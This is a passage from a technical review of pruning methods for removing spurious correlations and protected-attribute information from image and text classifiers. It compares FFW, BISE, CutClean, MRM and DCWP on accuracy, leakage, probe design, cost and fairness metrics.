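This comparison uses the same kind of mask throughout and varies how many layers it covers. Extending the mask further back than three layers improved accuracy by at most 1.7 points and leakage by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the gap between the two kinds of mask. But three layers of BERT contain many weight matrices, so this doesn't show how well a mask would work at the bottleneck alone.

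The weight masks also raised the classifier's accuracy on the worst combination of sentiment and genre. With the strong correlation in the training data, this accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 72.0% for adversarial training and 69.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without any correlation, there was no shortcut to avoid, and the weight mask did slightly worse, at 85.3% compared with 87.0% for adversarial training and 86.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

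### Does any pruning of the same size work?

A pruned network might rely less on the bias attribute just because it is smaller. To rule this out, Nahon and colleagues took the Biased-MNIST network trained at ρ = 0.99 and deleted its smallest weights without learning a mask.

| Share of weights deleted | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy of the bias head on colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.5% | 98.5% |
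| 50% | 88.1% | 99.0% |
| 75% | 78.2% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 98.3% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 77.5% |
| 97.5% | 9.5% | 41.0% |

This pruning destroys the network's information about the digits long before its information about the colour, although Nahon and colleagues describe it as destroying both. With 95% of the weights removed, the network recognises digits no better than chance, but the bias head still predicts the colour correctly 77.5% of the time. The reason may be that a few large weights are enough to distinguish ten background colours, while recognising shapes takes many weights together. In this example, compressing a biased network by this method therefore makes it more dependent on the shortcut.

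FFW deletes about the same share of the weights as the 50% row and gets the opposite result, but we can't tell from this control which part of FFW is responsible, because FFW learns from balanced images and deleting the smallest weights uses no images. A more informative control would be to learn a mask on the same balanced images without the information term (γ = 0), but the lowest γ that Nahon and colleagues report is 2.

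De Moura Matos and colleagues ran similar controls for whole filters, with no fine-tuning afterwards. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted filters at random, and more slowly in the test already mentioned, where they deleted the filters with the smallest weights. The gain from a learned mask therefore depends on which parts it removes, whether those are single weights or whole filters.

A network can also be made very sparse and still have information removed selectively. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, deleted up to 95% of its weights by magnitude, and then learned masks to separate the meaning of a sentence from its grammar. Learning the masks changed the sparsity by only about one percentage point. Even in very sparse networks, the representations of meaning did comparatively well on tests of meaning and comparatively badly on tests of grammar.

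### What each kind of mask costs

If neuron masks and weight masks are about equally accurate, the choice may depend on how many gates each needs. BISE, a neuron mask, needs 3,840 gates for the ResNet-18 that De Moura Matos and colleagues use on CelebA, while a weight mask needs a gate for nearly every one of the model's 11.18 million weights. For their BERT model, BISE needs 46,848 gates, while a weight mask needs one for nearly every one of 109 million weights.

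Using fewer gates mainly saves memory. Training commonly requires storing three 32-bit numbers for each gate: its value, its gradient and a running average of past gradients. For ResNet-18, that comes to about 134 megabytes for a weight mask and 46 kilobytes for BISE's mask. A finished mask needs one bit per gate, which is 1.4 megabytes for the weight mask and 480 bytes for BISE's. The difference could matter to someone storing many masks for one large network, perhaps one for each protected attribute. The number of gates has less effect on training time, because every step still passes the images through the whole network and the gradients back.

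Deleting whole filters after training also reduces the computation needed to run the network. On CelebA, BISE reduced the number of operations per image by 55%, from 1,819 million to about 822 million. Deleting a filter removes its weights and every weight in the next layer that is applied to its output. For example, the last convolutional layer of the Biased-MNIST network has 128 filters, each with a 7 × 7 window over 64 input channels, or 401,408 weights in total. Deleting half of the filters and half of the input channels leaves a quarter of the weights, 100,352. These form a smaller, ordinary layer that needs no special software.

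Pruning can remove a much smaller share of a network's operations than of its parameters. The CelebA network lost 67.6% of its parameters but only 55% of its operations. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.99, the figures were 92.2% and 58%. A convolutional layer applies its weights at every position of a grid, and the grids shrink towards the end of the network, so deleting a weight from the last stage saves far fewer operations than deleting one from the first. The last stage of ResNet-18 has about three quarters of the weights, but for images of the usual size its grid is 7 × 7, compared with 56 × 56 in the first stage.

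A weight mask sets scattered weights to zero but leaves the matrices at their original size. Graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Software can skip the zeros by storing only the remaining weights, but it must then also store their positions and fetch inputs from irregular places in memory. FFW's weight mask for Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99 keeps 53.5% of the weights. Storing a 32-bit value and a 32-bit position for each would take 7% more memory than storing the full matrices. Skipping zeros usually helps only when a much larger share of the weights is gone.

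Semi-structured pruning is a compromise between neuron masks and weight masks that deletes weights in small blocks or regular patterns. Recent Nvidia processors, including the A100 that Nahon and colleagues used, can multiply matrices up to twice as fast when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This pattern allows 11 of the 16 possible ways to mask four weights. A mask that follows it can still delete one of a neuron's weights and keep another, which was the advantage of weight masks in the earlier examples.

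FFW's weight masks delete close to half of the weights on Biased-MNIST and CelebA, but they wouldn't fit this pattern without changes. If the deletions at 46.5% sparsity were independent, 37% of the groups of four weights would have fewer than the two required zeros. Training would have to enforce the pattern, for instance by keeping only the two weights with the highest gate parameters in each group. Neither Nahon and colleagues nor De Moura Matos and colleagues tested masks of this kind, so it is unknown how much the restriction would reduce accuracy.

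## Is the bias information gone after pruning, or only harder to read?

On Biased-MNIST at ρ = 0.99, FFW seems to remove almost all the colour information from the bottleneck z. FFW's bias head predicted the colour with 98.45% accuracy before pruning and 15.74% after pruning with a weight mask, where guessing gives 10%. BISE seems to leave most of the colour information in place. De Moura Matos and colleagues attached a new colour classifier to the finished subnetwork and trained it for 100 epochs on balanced images. It reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for a classifier attached to the vanilla network. Pruning still raised accuracy on digits from 88.9% to 96.1%.

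BISE's two results don't contradict each other, and converting them to bits shows why. With ten equally frequent colours, a probe that is right with probability a shares at least

$$\log_2 10 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{9}$$

bits with the colour. (This is a case of Fano's inequality, and the minimum applies when the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine colours.) An accuracy of 82.1% gives 2.08 of the possible 3.32 bits, and 97.6% gives 3.08. The bottleneck must contain at least as much as the probe gets out of it, so at least 2.08 bits survived the pruning.

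The predictions contain far less information about colour than z does. If the pruned network's mistakes are equally common on every colour, and each wrong answer is the digit usually paired with the background colour, the predictions share only about 0.01 bits of information with the colour on balanced data. So the classifier head's predictions can be almost independent of colour even though a new head trained on the same z can still predict the colour correctly most of the time.

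### Five differences between FFW and BISE

That leaves the gap between 15.74% and 82.1%. The two experiments start from similar networks but differ in almost everything else.

| | FFW | BISE |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to learn the mask | Balanced, ρ = 0.1 | Biased, ρ = 0.99 |
| Strength of the information term, γ | 10 | 1 |
| What the mask deletes | Weights (or neurons) | Filters |
| Sparsity | 46.5% | 20.9% |
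| Source of the colour accuracy | Head trained alongside the mask | Fresh probe |

FFW's neuron mask, like a filter mask, deletes whole units, and its bias head scored 16.89%, about the same as with the weight mask. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the deleted unit's size, so we can't conclude from them that weight masks remove colour and filter masks don't.

The last row of the table may matter a great deal. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text encoders against an adversary that tried to predict a protected attribute with two values. The adversary's accuracy settled around 50%, which suggested that all the information about the attribute was gone, but some remained. In one case the adversary scored 49.0% after 50 epochs, while a new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data,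 reached 56.0%. The training had removed some of the information, since new classifiers did better on encoders trained without the adversary.

A seven-point gap would still leave FFW's 16% far below 82%. But that experiment changed the encoder's weights and used a different objective, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap would be for FFW. The softmax measure that FFW minimises can also fall merely because the head becomes less confident. Nahon and colleagues don't report results from a newly trained probe.

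One result suggests that FFW's bias head may read z poorly even without a mask working against it. In the unpruned eyeglasses network, the head predicted gender with 50.00% accuracy, which is what it would score on a balanced test set by giving the same answer for every face. Nahon and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary training ignores some attributes. But in *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, Tartaglione trained the same architecture to recognise eyeglasses, on balanced data, and a second head predicted gender with 69.5% accuracy. The training settings differed, so the two networks may have contained different amounts of gender information. Training a new probe on Nahon and colleagues' network would show whether the bias head missed gender information there.

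### What does a failing bias head guarantee?

Nahon and colleagues write that FFW provides "some guarantees" about the bias information that the classifier head can extract, because they treat the bias head's accuracy as an upper bound on it. Information theory supports a different statement. Both heads compute their outputs from z, so neither output can contain more information about b than z does:

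$$I(b;\hat y)\le I(b;z), \qquad I(b;\hat b)\le I(b;z)$$

The classifier head can use only the information in z. The bias head's score is a lower estimate of how much colour information z contains, so a low score doesn't put an upper limit on how much the classifier head can use. It may mean that z contains little colour information, or that this particular bias head failed to extract it.

De Moura Matos and colleagues' version of the bound holds only if the bias head is perfect, and successful pruning makes a perfect bias head impossible. Even their own fresh probe is only 82.1% accurate.

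A narrower version of the claim is true. The classifier head picks the highest of ten linear scores, so renaming its outputs from digits to colours turns it into the same kind of linear colour head that FFW uses. The best possible linear colour head must therefore match the colour at least as often as the renamed digit head. This argument holds for accuracy, provided there are as many colours as digits and training has found the best head.

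For FFW's network, though, this bound is weaker than the one the task accuracy already implies, even if no linear head can beat the bias head's 15.74%. On balanced data, the digit paired with the background is the correct one for 10% of images. On the others, the prediction can match the paired digit only if the network makes a mistake, which it does on 2.2% of all images. So the predictions follow the colour on at most 12.2% of images.

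The narrower claim also depends on the number of classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves a guarantee for the case where the task and the attribute b each have two values. If both values of b are equally common and no linear classifier predicts b with more than 51% accuracy, then the share of examples that any linear task head assigns to a class can differ by at most two percentage points between the groups. For hair colour and gender, a bias head at chance would therefore be good evidence that the predictions differ little between the groups, if no other linear head did better.

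The guarantee fails with more classes. Suppose the four points (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are equally frequent, and b is +1 when the two coordinates have the same sign. A linear bias head trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can do no better than predict 50% everywhere. But a linear head with four classes can identify the point, which determines b.

This can also happen in real representations. Ravfogel and colleagues used a learned projection to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, until linear classifiers were at most two points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained heads with several classes to reveal gender through the predicted class, and four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all of it. Ordinary two-class heads, trained to predict professions, leaked much less. The result matters most when other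 people can train their own classifiers on z. If only the original head will ever use z, measuring that head's behaviour on balanced data is a more direct test.

### Leakage without correlation

A network can keep information about an attribute that its head doesn't use, because the training loss depends only on the head's scores and the unused information doesn't increase it.

Tartaglione's Biased-MNIST network still contained colour information at ρ = 0.1. Three debiasing methods also left colour information in the bottleneck in the same experiments. On faces, with training data balanced between the task and gender, the second head predicted gender with 92.9% accuracy from a network trained to recognise heavy makeup, higher than the network's 90.6% accuracy on makeup itself.

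*CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on other datasets, again with y and b balanced. A linear head predicted gender with 87.6% accuracy from a hair-colour network, and land or water with 89.0% accuracy from a bird-recognition network. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, it predicted the type of image damage with 62.9% accuracy.

Balancing the training data can therefore stop a network from relying on an attribute without removing the attribute from z. A mask that mainly improves accuracy on balanced data should have the same effect. BISE's gain in accuracy hardly depended on its information term, so the 82.1% on colour is less surprising. De Moura Matos and colleagues didn't probe the version without the information term, so we don't know whether that term made colour any harder to read.

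### CutClean: retrain first, then prune

CutClean explicitly aims to remove private information, so its results seem to be the best evidence that pruning can do this. The results below are averages over three runs on test images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the other networks are ResNet-18s.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, before / after | Bias head, before / after | Channels deleted |
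|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, gender | 91.81 / 90.32% | 87.59 / 62.73% | 60% |
| Heavy makeup, gender | 77.65 / 73.11% | 80.30 / 64.39% | 30% |
| Waterbirds, background | 88.76 / 86.55% | 88.96 / 64.56% | 20% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, type of damage | 84.23 / 81.36% | 62.87 / 13.33% | 10% |
| Blond hair, gender (ViT-B/16) | 90.19 / 84.72% | 86.90 / 61.73% | 50% |

The makeup row is weak evidence because its test set appears to contain only 88 images. All the averages in the row are consistent with three runs on a set of that size. The set is presumably small because balancing it requires images of men with heavy makeup, and CelebA has few of them.

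The other rows look impressive, but the method behind them trains all the weights for 400 epochs before it deletes anything. Magliolo and colleagues start with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and attach a linear bias head to every block of layers. In each training batch, the bias heads learn to predict b, and the rest of the network learns to lower the task loss plus γ times the information terms of all the heads. This is close to Tartaglione's method with more heads, and unlike FFW and BISE, which never change a weight.

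CutClean then deletes the channels with the smallest average absolute weights in each layer. This criterion does not measure how much a channel contributes to predicting the private attribute, although the paper's introduction describes pruning the components that contribute most to that prediction. Magliolo and colleagues then train the pruned network for ten more epochs with the same objective. They repeat this for a range of sparsity levels, discard every network whose last bias head scores above a threshold on validation images, and keep the remaining network with the best task accuracy.

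For hair colour, retraining alone lowered the bias head's accuracy on validation images from 90.61% to 61.13%, before any channels were pruned. After pruning and further training, its accuracy was 62.73% on test images. The two figures come from different images, but they don't suggest that pruning removed any more information about gender. The evidence from Corrupted-CIFAR10 is clearer. In the version without training after pruning, the selected sparsity was 0%, so no channels were removed, and the bias head scored 14.59% on test images. Nearly all of the drop from 62.87% therefore happened without pruning.

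The threshold also explains why the results for two-valued attributes are so alike. It was 65% for all of them, and the selected networks scored between 61.7% and 64.6%. The procedure selects for task accuracy among the networks that meet the threshold, so it doesn't favor one that leaks much less than the threshold allows.

The remaining runs without training after pruning show what deleting small channels does by itself:

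| Task | Task accuracy | Bias head | Channels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 88.84% | 61.02% | 5% |
| Heavy makeup | 55.30% | 59.47% | 40% |
| Waterbirds | 50.00% | 50.00% | 95% |
| Blond hair (ViT-B/16) | 79.03% | 64.02% | 10% |

On Waterbirds, both the task head and the bias head perform at chance after pruning, so the bias information was lost along with the information needed for the task. The retrained network's bias-head accuracy on validation images was 69.23%, which is above the threshold, so it needed some pruning to pass. But deleting 15% of the channels was enough to reduce task accuracy to chance.

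When the network was trained after pruning, heavier pruning could make the attribute easier to read. Magliolo and colleagues observed this for hair colour, where the last bias head recovered some of its accuracy at high sparsity, but they don't explain it. The retrained network may have learned to cancel gender information by subtracting one channel from another, as in the earlier example where z₁ = h₁ − h₂. Deleting one channel would then expose the gender information in the other. If so, pruning a network after removing an attribute can undo part of the removal, and any test for the attribute has to come after the last deletion.

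A stronger penalty didn't always help either. On Waterbirds, the bias head's validation accuracy was lowest at γ = 1 and rose to 83.63% at γ = 1000. All CutClean's leakage figures come from linear heads that the network was trained against, so they are open to the same doubt as FFW's.

CutClean shows that deleting 60% of a retrained network's channels can leave task accuracy 1.5 points below the baseline, with gender still much harder to read than it was. This is a useful result about compression, but it isn't evidence that deletion removes bias information.

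### How to test whether the information is gone

Complete removal would mean that z has the same distribution for every value of b, which no probe can prove. If a mask shrinks the colour signal by a factor of 1,000, z may look the same on every background, but a head with weights 1,000 times larger will recover the signal as before. A probe can prove that information is present, but if it fails, the information may still be there in a form that this probe couldn't find with this much data. The best available test is therefore a serious attempt to recover b from z.

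After the mask is final, a new probe should be trained until it stops improving. It should use images that weren't used to learn the mask, because the gates may have overfitted to their training images. He et al. describe an extreme case with LEACE, a linear erasure method that guards only against linear predictors. On the data used to fit LEACE, even a fully trained linear probe performs at chance by construction, so its failure there doesn't show whether the information is gone. They therefore fit the eraser on one group of people, train the probes on a second and test them on a third.

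A linear probe alone can't show that bias information is gone. After INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance, a non-linear classifier could still predict gender with 85% accuracy. The bias heads in FFW, BISE and CutClean are all linear, so they could miss information that remains in non-linear form. He et al. train both a logistic regression and a small non-linear network, and report whichever does better on validation data.

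Balanced data prevents the probe from using the task as a substitute for the attribute, but it can hide another leak. Suppose that y and b are independent coin tosses and that z contains only whether they agree. Then z alone doesn't help predict b, but z and y together determine it exactly. A useful bottleneck also contains y, so a non-linear probe could combine the two to recover b, while a linear one might fail. To detect this, He and colleagues propose measuring the probe's success separately among examples with the same y. They also recommend checking each class, since an average can hide one class in which the attribute is easy to read.

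Several runs are necessary because removal can succeed in one and fail in another. BISE's 82.1% has a standard deviation of 7.3 points. In Tartaglione's hair-colour experiment with γ = 0.5, accuracy on gender averaged 53.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The average suggests near-complete removal, but nine runs at about 50% and one at about 84% would produce the same figures, and 84% is what the second head scored with no removal. The paper doesn't report the individual runs, so this split is a guess, but a failed run would matter to anyone deploying a single network.

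By these standards, the evidence on pruning is limited. BISE's fresh probe covers one dataset at one correlation level. The other good evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' probes of masked BERT models. These probes also predicted the unwanted attribute well above chance, with accuracies from 60% to 79%.

Determining whether the predictions depend on b requires a separate test. Nahon and colleagues show a heat map of one Biased-MNIST image, in which the strongest activity moves from the area around the digit to the digit itself after pruning. A better test, and an easy one on this dataset, would be to show the network the same digit on all ten backgrounds and count how often its prediction changes.

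With photographs of faces, one can't change the gender and leave everything else as it was, so the test has to compare groups. Ravfogel and colleagues use the *independence gap*, which adds up the differences between two groups in how often the model predicts each class:

$$\sum_{k}\bigl|\,P(\hat y=k\mid b=0)-P(\hat y=k\mid b=1)\,\bigr|$$

If a network calls 52% of women and 47% of men blond on balanced data, the gap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Women and men should also be compared within each class, because opposite errors can cancel out. For example, a network that misses 5% of blond women, calls 5% of dark-haired women blond and makes no mistakes on men has a gap of zero.

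## When does a biased network contain a subnetwork worth extracting?

FFW and BISE leave the surviving weights and the classifier head unchanged, so the pruned encoder has to supply shape information in the form that the head already uses. If the network has learned only to recognise colours, a mask presumably can't uncover anything else.

According to Malach and colleagues' theorem, a wide enough network with random weights contains a good subnetwork for almost any task, so training is not strictly necessary. But a small image network may not be wide enough, and gradient descent may not find the right mask. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a given biased network contains a useful subnetwork.

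### Pruning after one epoch and after ten

Nahon and colleagues stopped vanilla training early on Biased-MNIST with ρ = 0.99, then applied FFW. One epoch is 600 batches of 100 images. After only ten batches, which contain about ten conflicting images, the network had fully learned the colour rule. FFW's subnetwork scored 9.98% on balanced images, no better than guessing. The subnetwork's accuracy was still at chance after 300 batches of vanilla training and averaged 13.5% after a full epoch.

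After ten epochs, the subnetwork averaged 46.4% accuracy, although the vanilla network scored only 16.7%. The standard deviation across the three runs was large, at 18.7 points. The encoder had probably begun to respond to shape while colour still dominated the head's scores. The subnetwork's accuracy rose further with longer training, reaching 97.8% when the network was fully trained.

A network that is stopped early is therefore a poor candidate for pruning, though a good source of guessed bias labels for BISE.

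The linear model of Park and colleagues, with one core feature and D spurious features that each match y with probability p, suggests why shape takes so long. With an exponential loss, unlimited data and very small training steps, each spurious weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). The core weight w₀ never stops growing. Once the spurious weights have settled, it follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^{w_0} = \left[4p(1-p)\right]^{D/2}$$

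With 15 spurious features, the right-hand side is 0.74 for p = 0.6 but only 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for p = 0.99. At p = 0.99, the spurious features already classify almost every example confidently, so the loss and its gradient are tiny. The core weight would still outgrow all the others given unlimited time, but in practice training ends long before that. When Park and colleagues trained such a classifier for 500 epochs, the average spurious weight became about as large as the core weight as p approached 0.99.

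These rates don't apply to Biased-MNIST, which has a single background colour instead of 15 independent cues. But longer training helps in both the model and the FFW experiment, and the model predicts that the training time needed gets much longer as the correlation gets stronger.

### Sixty conflicting images

At ρ = 0.999, with only 60 conflicting images, the vanilla network performed at chance. FFW's neuron mask raised accuracy to 19.91% and its weight mask to 22.29%, while BISE reached 15.7%.

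De Moura Matos and colleagues suggest that no good subnetwork may exist here, because FFW failed to find one even though it searched with balanced images. That seems likely to me given how little the vanilla network had learned, but a failed search can't prove it.

 

The 60 images contain enough information to learn the shapes. BCon+BBal, which trains all the weights with a contrastive loss and a correction for the bias, scored 94.0% in Nahon and colleagues' comparison. The limit on pruning at this correlation level therefore comes from the frozen weights. When De Moura Matos and colleagues fine-tuned the weights that BISE had kept, using the same biased images and the weighted loss, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 60.5%. Their comparison doesn't include the unpruned network fine-tuned the same way, so it can't show how much the mask contributed to that gain.

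A network with low vanilla accuracy can still contain a subnetwork worth extracting. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.995, the vanilla network scored 20.5% and FFW's subnetworks about 52%. Nahon and colleagues suggest that image damage is easy to remove by pruning. Another possible reason is that this network, a ResNet-18, was pretrained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and some of the features it learned may have survived the biased training. Repeating the experiment without ImageNet pretraining would show which explanation is right.

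### What the balanced images contribute

FFW learns its Biased-MNIST mask from 36,000 balanced images, about 32,400 of them bias-conflicting, while the biased training set at ρ = 0.99 has only 600 bias-conflicting images. Nahon and colleagues compare FFW with methods that learn from biased images, so FFW has an advantage unrelated to pruning. A fairer comparison would let every method use the same balanced images, for example to retrain the classifier head.

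Without that advantage, FFW scored only 80.6% on biased images at ρ = 0.99, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with 88.9% for the vanilla network. BISE, which weights the loss, reached 96.1% on the same kind of data.

However, weighting can't fully replace balanced data. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 at ρ = 0.99, BISE's subnetworks averaged 23.1%, below the vanilla network's 26.9%. FFW got about 58% from a similar vanilla network using balanced images, so BISE's vanilla network probably contained a good subnetwork that BISE failed to find.

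### Earlier searches with weight masks

Before FFW, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that masked BERT, proposed looking for an unbiased subnetwork in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that would train equally well on its own. They hypothesized that some subnetwork does better than the full network when the test data lack the training set's spurious correlations.

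Their method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), trains the full network, learns a weight mask for it and then retrains the remaining weights from their initial values. It treats each mask entry as a coin toss and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. To find out whether a biased network contains a good subnetwork, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues learned a mask on coloured digits with the same distribution as the test data. They found one that recognised digits well, but this kind of data helped their search, as it did FFW's.

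Because MRM includes a retraining step, its success shows that a certain pattern of connections is a good starting point for training. Nahon and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the already trained weights contain a good subnetwork, which is what FFW looks for.

Park and colleagues tested MRM without any unbiased data. On coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, it scored 61.0% on balanced images, compared with 62.4% for the vanilla network. They attribute this result to the gap between the training and test bounds described earlier. The gap exists whenever the trained network gives spurious features some positive weight, which in their model always happens after a finite training time.

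The remedy follows from the same bounds. Suppose that in a share φ of the examples used to learn the mask, every spurious feature points to the wrong class. The sum over spurious weights in the training bound then has the factor

$$2p(1-\varphi) - 1$$

instead of 2p − 1. For p = 0.95, the factor is 0.9 without such examples, 0.43 when they make up a quarter of the data and zero when they make up 47%. At that point the training bound equals the test bound, and keeping spurious weights no longer lowers either.

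### The contrastive remedy

Park and colleagues' method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP), approximates this mixture without bias labels. It first trains a separate network with a loss that favours easy examples, so that this network relies heavily on the shortcut. It then treats the images this network gets wrong as conflicting and samples them up to 80 times as often while learning the mask.

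It also adds a contrastive loss on the distances between bottleneck vectors. Spurious features distort these distances. In the linear model with 15 spurious features and p = 0.95, before the layer is trained, the expected cosine similarity is 0.82 between two training examples of the same class, but only 0.06 between a training example and a same-class example from the balanced test set.

Let zᵢ be the bottleneck vector of image i, scaled to unit length. The contrastive loss for that image is

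$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j\in P}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/t)}{\sum_{a\in A}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/t)}$$

where t is a constant. The loss falls when zᵢ moves closer to the images in P and further from those in A. If image i is conflicting, P contains all other images of its class and A the other conflicting images. If it is aligned, P contains the conflicting images of its class and A the other aligned images. Aligned images of one class therefore move apart unless something other than the shared colour holds them together.

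After pruning, DCWP fine-tunes the remaining weights. On the coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, it reached 93.4%, about 32 points more than MRM. Fine-tuning from the trained weights also worked better than first resetting them to their original values, as MRM does.

Because DCWP changes the weights, its accuracy alone doesn't show that pruning helped. Park and colleagues therefore ran the same final training with and without pruning, on coloured digits with 1% conflicting images. (They chose an optimiser that lowers all the scores, to make the differences easier to see.)

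| Loss in the final training | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| Conflicting images sampled more often | 73.2% | 84.8% |
| The same, with the contrastive loss | 79.3% | 88.0% |

Pruning adds 7 to 12 points in each row. Sampling conflicting images more often adds at least 30 points, so most of the improvement comes from the sampling. On CelebA, pruning raised accuracy in the worst group from 67.9% to 79.3%. Both networks had the same extra training, so this comparison is better evidence for pruning than a comparison with the vanilla network alone.

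### BISE on faces, damaged photographs and comments

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested BISE more widely. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data, except for CivilComments, where it gives accuracy in the worst group. "Chosen mask" is the mask that did best on a validation set. "Last mask" is the one from the end of the search, so selecting it doesn't require a validation set. The fine-tuned network starts from the last mask for Corrupted-CIFAR10 and from the chosen mask for the other datasets.

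| Data | Vanilla | Chosen mask | Last mask | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.99 | 88.9% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.995 | 75.1% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.997 | 66.1% | 90.8% | 88.3% | 95.9% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 76.5% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| CivilComments | 59.6% | 80.4% | 67.9% | 81.0% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.95 | 47.2% | – | 55.4% | 57.2% |
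| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.98 | 33.4% | – | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.99 | 26.9% | – | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, ρ = 0.995 | 22.0% | – | 21.9% | 34.2% |

Choosing the mask with a validation set makes little difference on the image datasets but a large one on CivilComments, where the last mask gains only 8 points, compared with 21 for the chosen mask. The last mask also deletes 46% of the neurons instead of 26%, so the search may have gone past a good subnetwork. BISE doesn't need balanced data to learn its masks, but on this dataset it needs suitable validation data to choose which one to keep.

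Fine-tuning helps most where the mask alone performs worst. At ρ = 0.99 on Corrupted-CIFAR10, it adds 19 points and reduces the standard deviation from 11.4 points to 0.4. On CivilComments, it adds 0.6 points, at a learning rate a thousand times lower than in the original training, so the weights can hardly have changed.

BISE also works when bias labels are inferred from the errors of a second, briefly trained network, with misclassified images counted as conflicting. On Biased-MNIST, the chosen masks scored within half a point of those learned with true labels at all three correlation levels. On CelebA, accuracy fell from 89.7% with true labels to 87.5% with the chosen mask, or 85.1% with the last mask. The CelebA figures are averages over the three best runs, so typical results may be worse.

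Guessing which images are conflicting can lower the score more when the second network makes many ordinary mistakes. On Corrupted-CIFAR10 with 1% conflicting images, Park and colleagues tried flagging them with a simple early-stopped network, but only 20% of the flagged images were conflicting. DCWP scored 36.2% with those flags, compared with 41.6% when 86% of the flagged images were conflicting. Both scores were well above the vanilla network's 28.0%.

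FFW and BISE can't be ranked by their scores because their vanilla baselines differ. At ρ = 0.997 on Biased-MNIST, FFW's neuron mask reached 92.5% from a baseline of 46.0%, and BISE reached 90.8% from 66.1%. Their gains can't be compared either, since a better vanilla network leaves less to correct and probably contains more shape information to extract. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained their network for 100 epochs at this correlation level and 80 at the lower ones. Differences in training may explain part of the gap between the baselines.

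### Two shortcuts at once

In the training set of Multi-Color MNIST, only one image in 2,000 has two background colours that are both associated with the wrong digit. A network can classify all the others correctly by colour if it uses the side whose colour matches the digit, so learning shapes would improve its training accuracy even less than at ρ = 0.999 on Biased-MNIST.

The table shows accuracy for each combination of colours. The second column gives the share of images that each combination would have if neither colour were correlated with the digit. The last row was calculated from these shares and doesn't appear in either paper.

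| Colours that fit the digit | Share | Vanilla (FFW paper) | FFW | Vanilla (BISE paper) | BISE | BISE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 100.0% | 34.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 9% | 97.7% | 35.2% | 97.2% | 88.8% | 97.5% |
| Right only | 9% | 30.4% | 39.9% | 30.3% | 44.5% | 71.1% |
| Neither | 81% | 7.7% | 35.9% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Plain average of the four | | 58.9% | 36.4% | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% |
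| Average weighted by share | | 18.7% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 19.2% | 27.3% |

FFW makes accuracy almost equal across the four groups, so its predictions no longer depend much on either colour. The plain average, which both papers report, falls from 58.9% to 36.4%, but it gives half of its weight to images whose left colour reveals the digit. On data where the colours are uncorrelated with the digit, FFW would almost double the accuracy, from 18.7% to 36.1%. It would also do better than BISE with fine-tuning, though FFW again has the advantage of balanced images.

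An accuracy of 36% is still poor for recognising digits. FFW seems to have removed most of the colour information from a network that contained little shape information, as it did at ρ = 0.999.

BISE hardly improves the group in which neither colour fits, from 5.2% to 7.7%. Its largest gain is in the group where only the right colour fits. Fine-tuning raises that group to 71.1%, but the group where neither colour fits reaches only 13.7%. Much of the apparent improvement therefore comes from relying on the right colour when the left one does not fit. Nam and colleagues' method is a more extreme case. It switched from relying on the left colour to relying on the right, scoring 98.6% when only the right colour fitted and 4.7% when only the left one did.

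## Which units should be pruned in language models: heads, neurons or weights?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps one vector per token. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. First, *attention heads* move information between tokens, such as from a name to a later pronoun. Then a *feed-forward* block of neurons processes each token separately. According to *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), feed-forward neurons store features and knowledge that later heads depend on. Both steps add their results to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use its earlier contents.

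GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a feed-forward block of 3,072 neurons. Each head outputs 64 numbers per token. In total, the model has 144 heads, 36,864 feed-forward neurons and more than 100 million weights. *I CAN Debias* (2026) uses "neuron" more broadly, for any row or column of a weight matrix in either the attention or the feed-forward part, so pruning "neurons" in this sense can delete part of a head.

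Most studies of pruned language models measure biased output, such as different advice about people with different names. Only a few test whether a classifier can still predict the attribute from the model's internal values.

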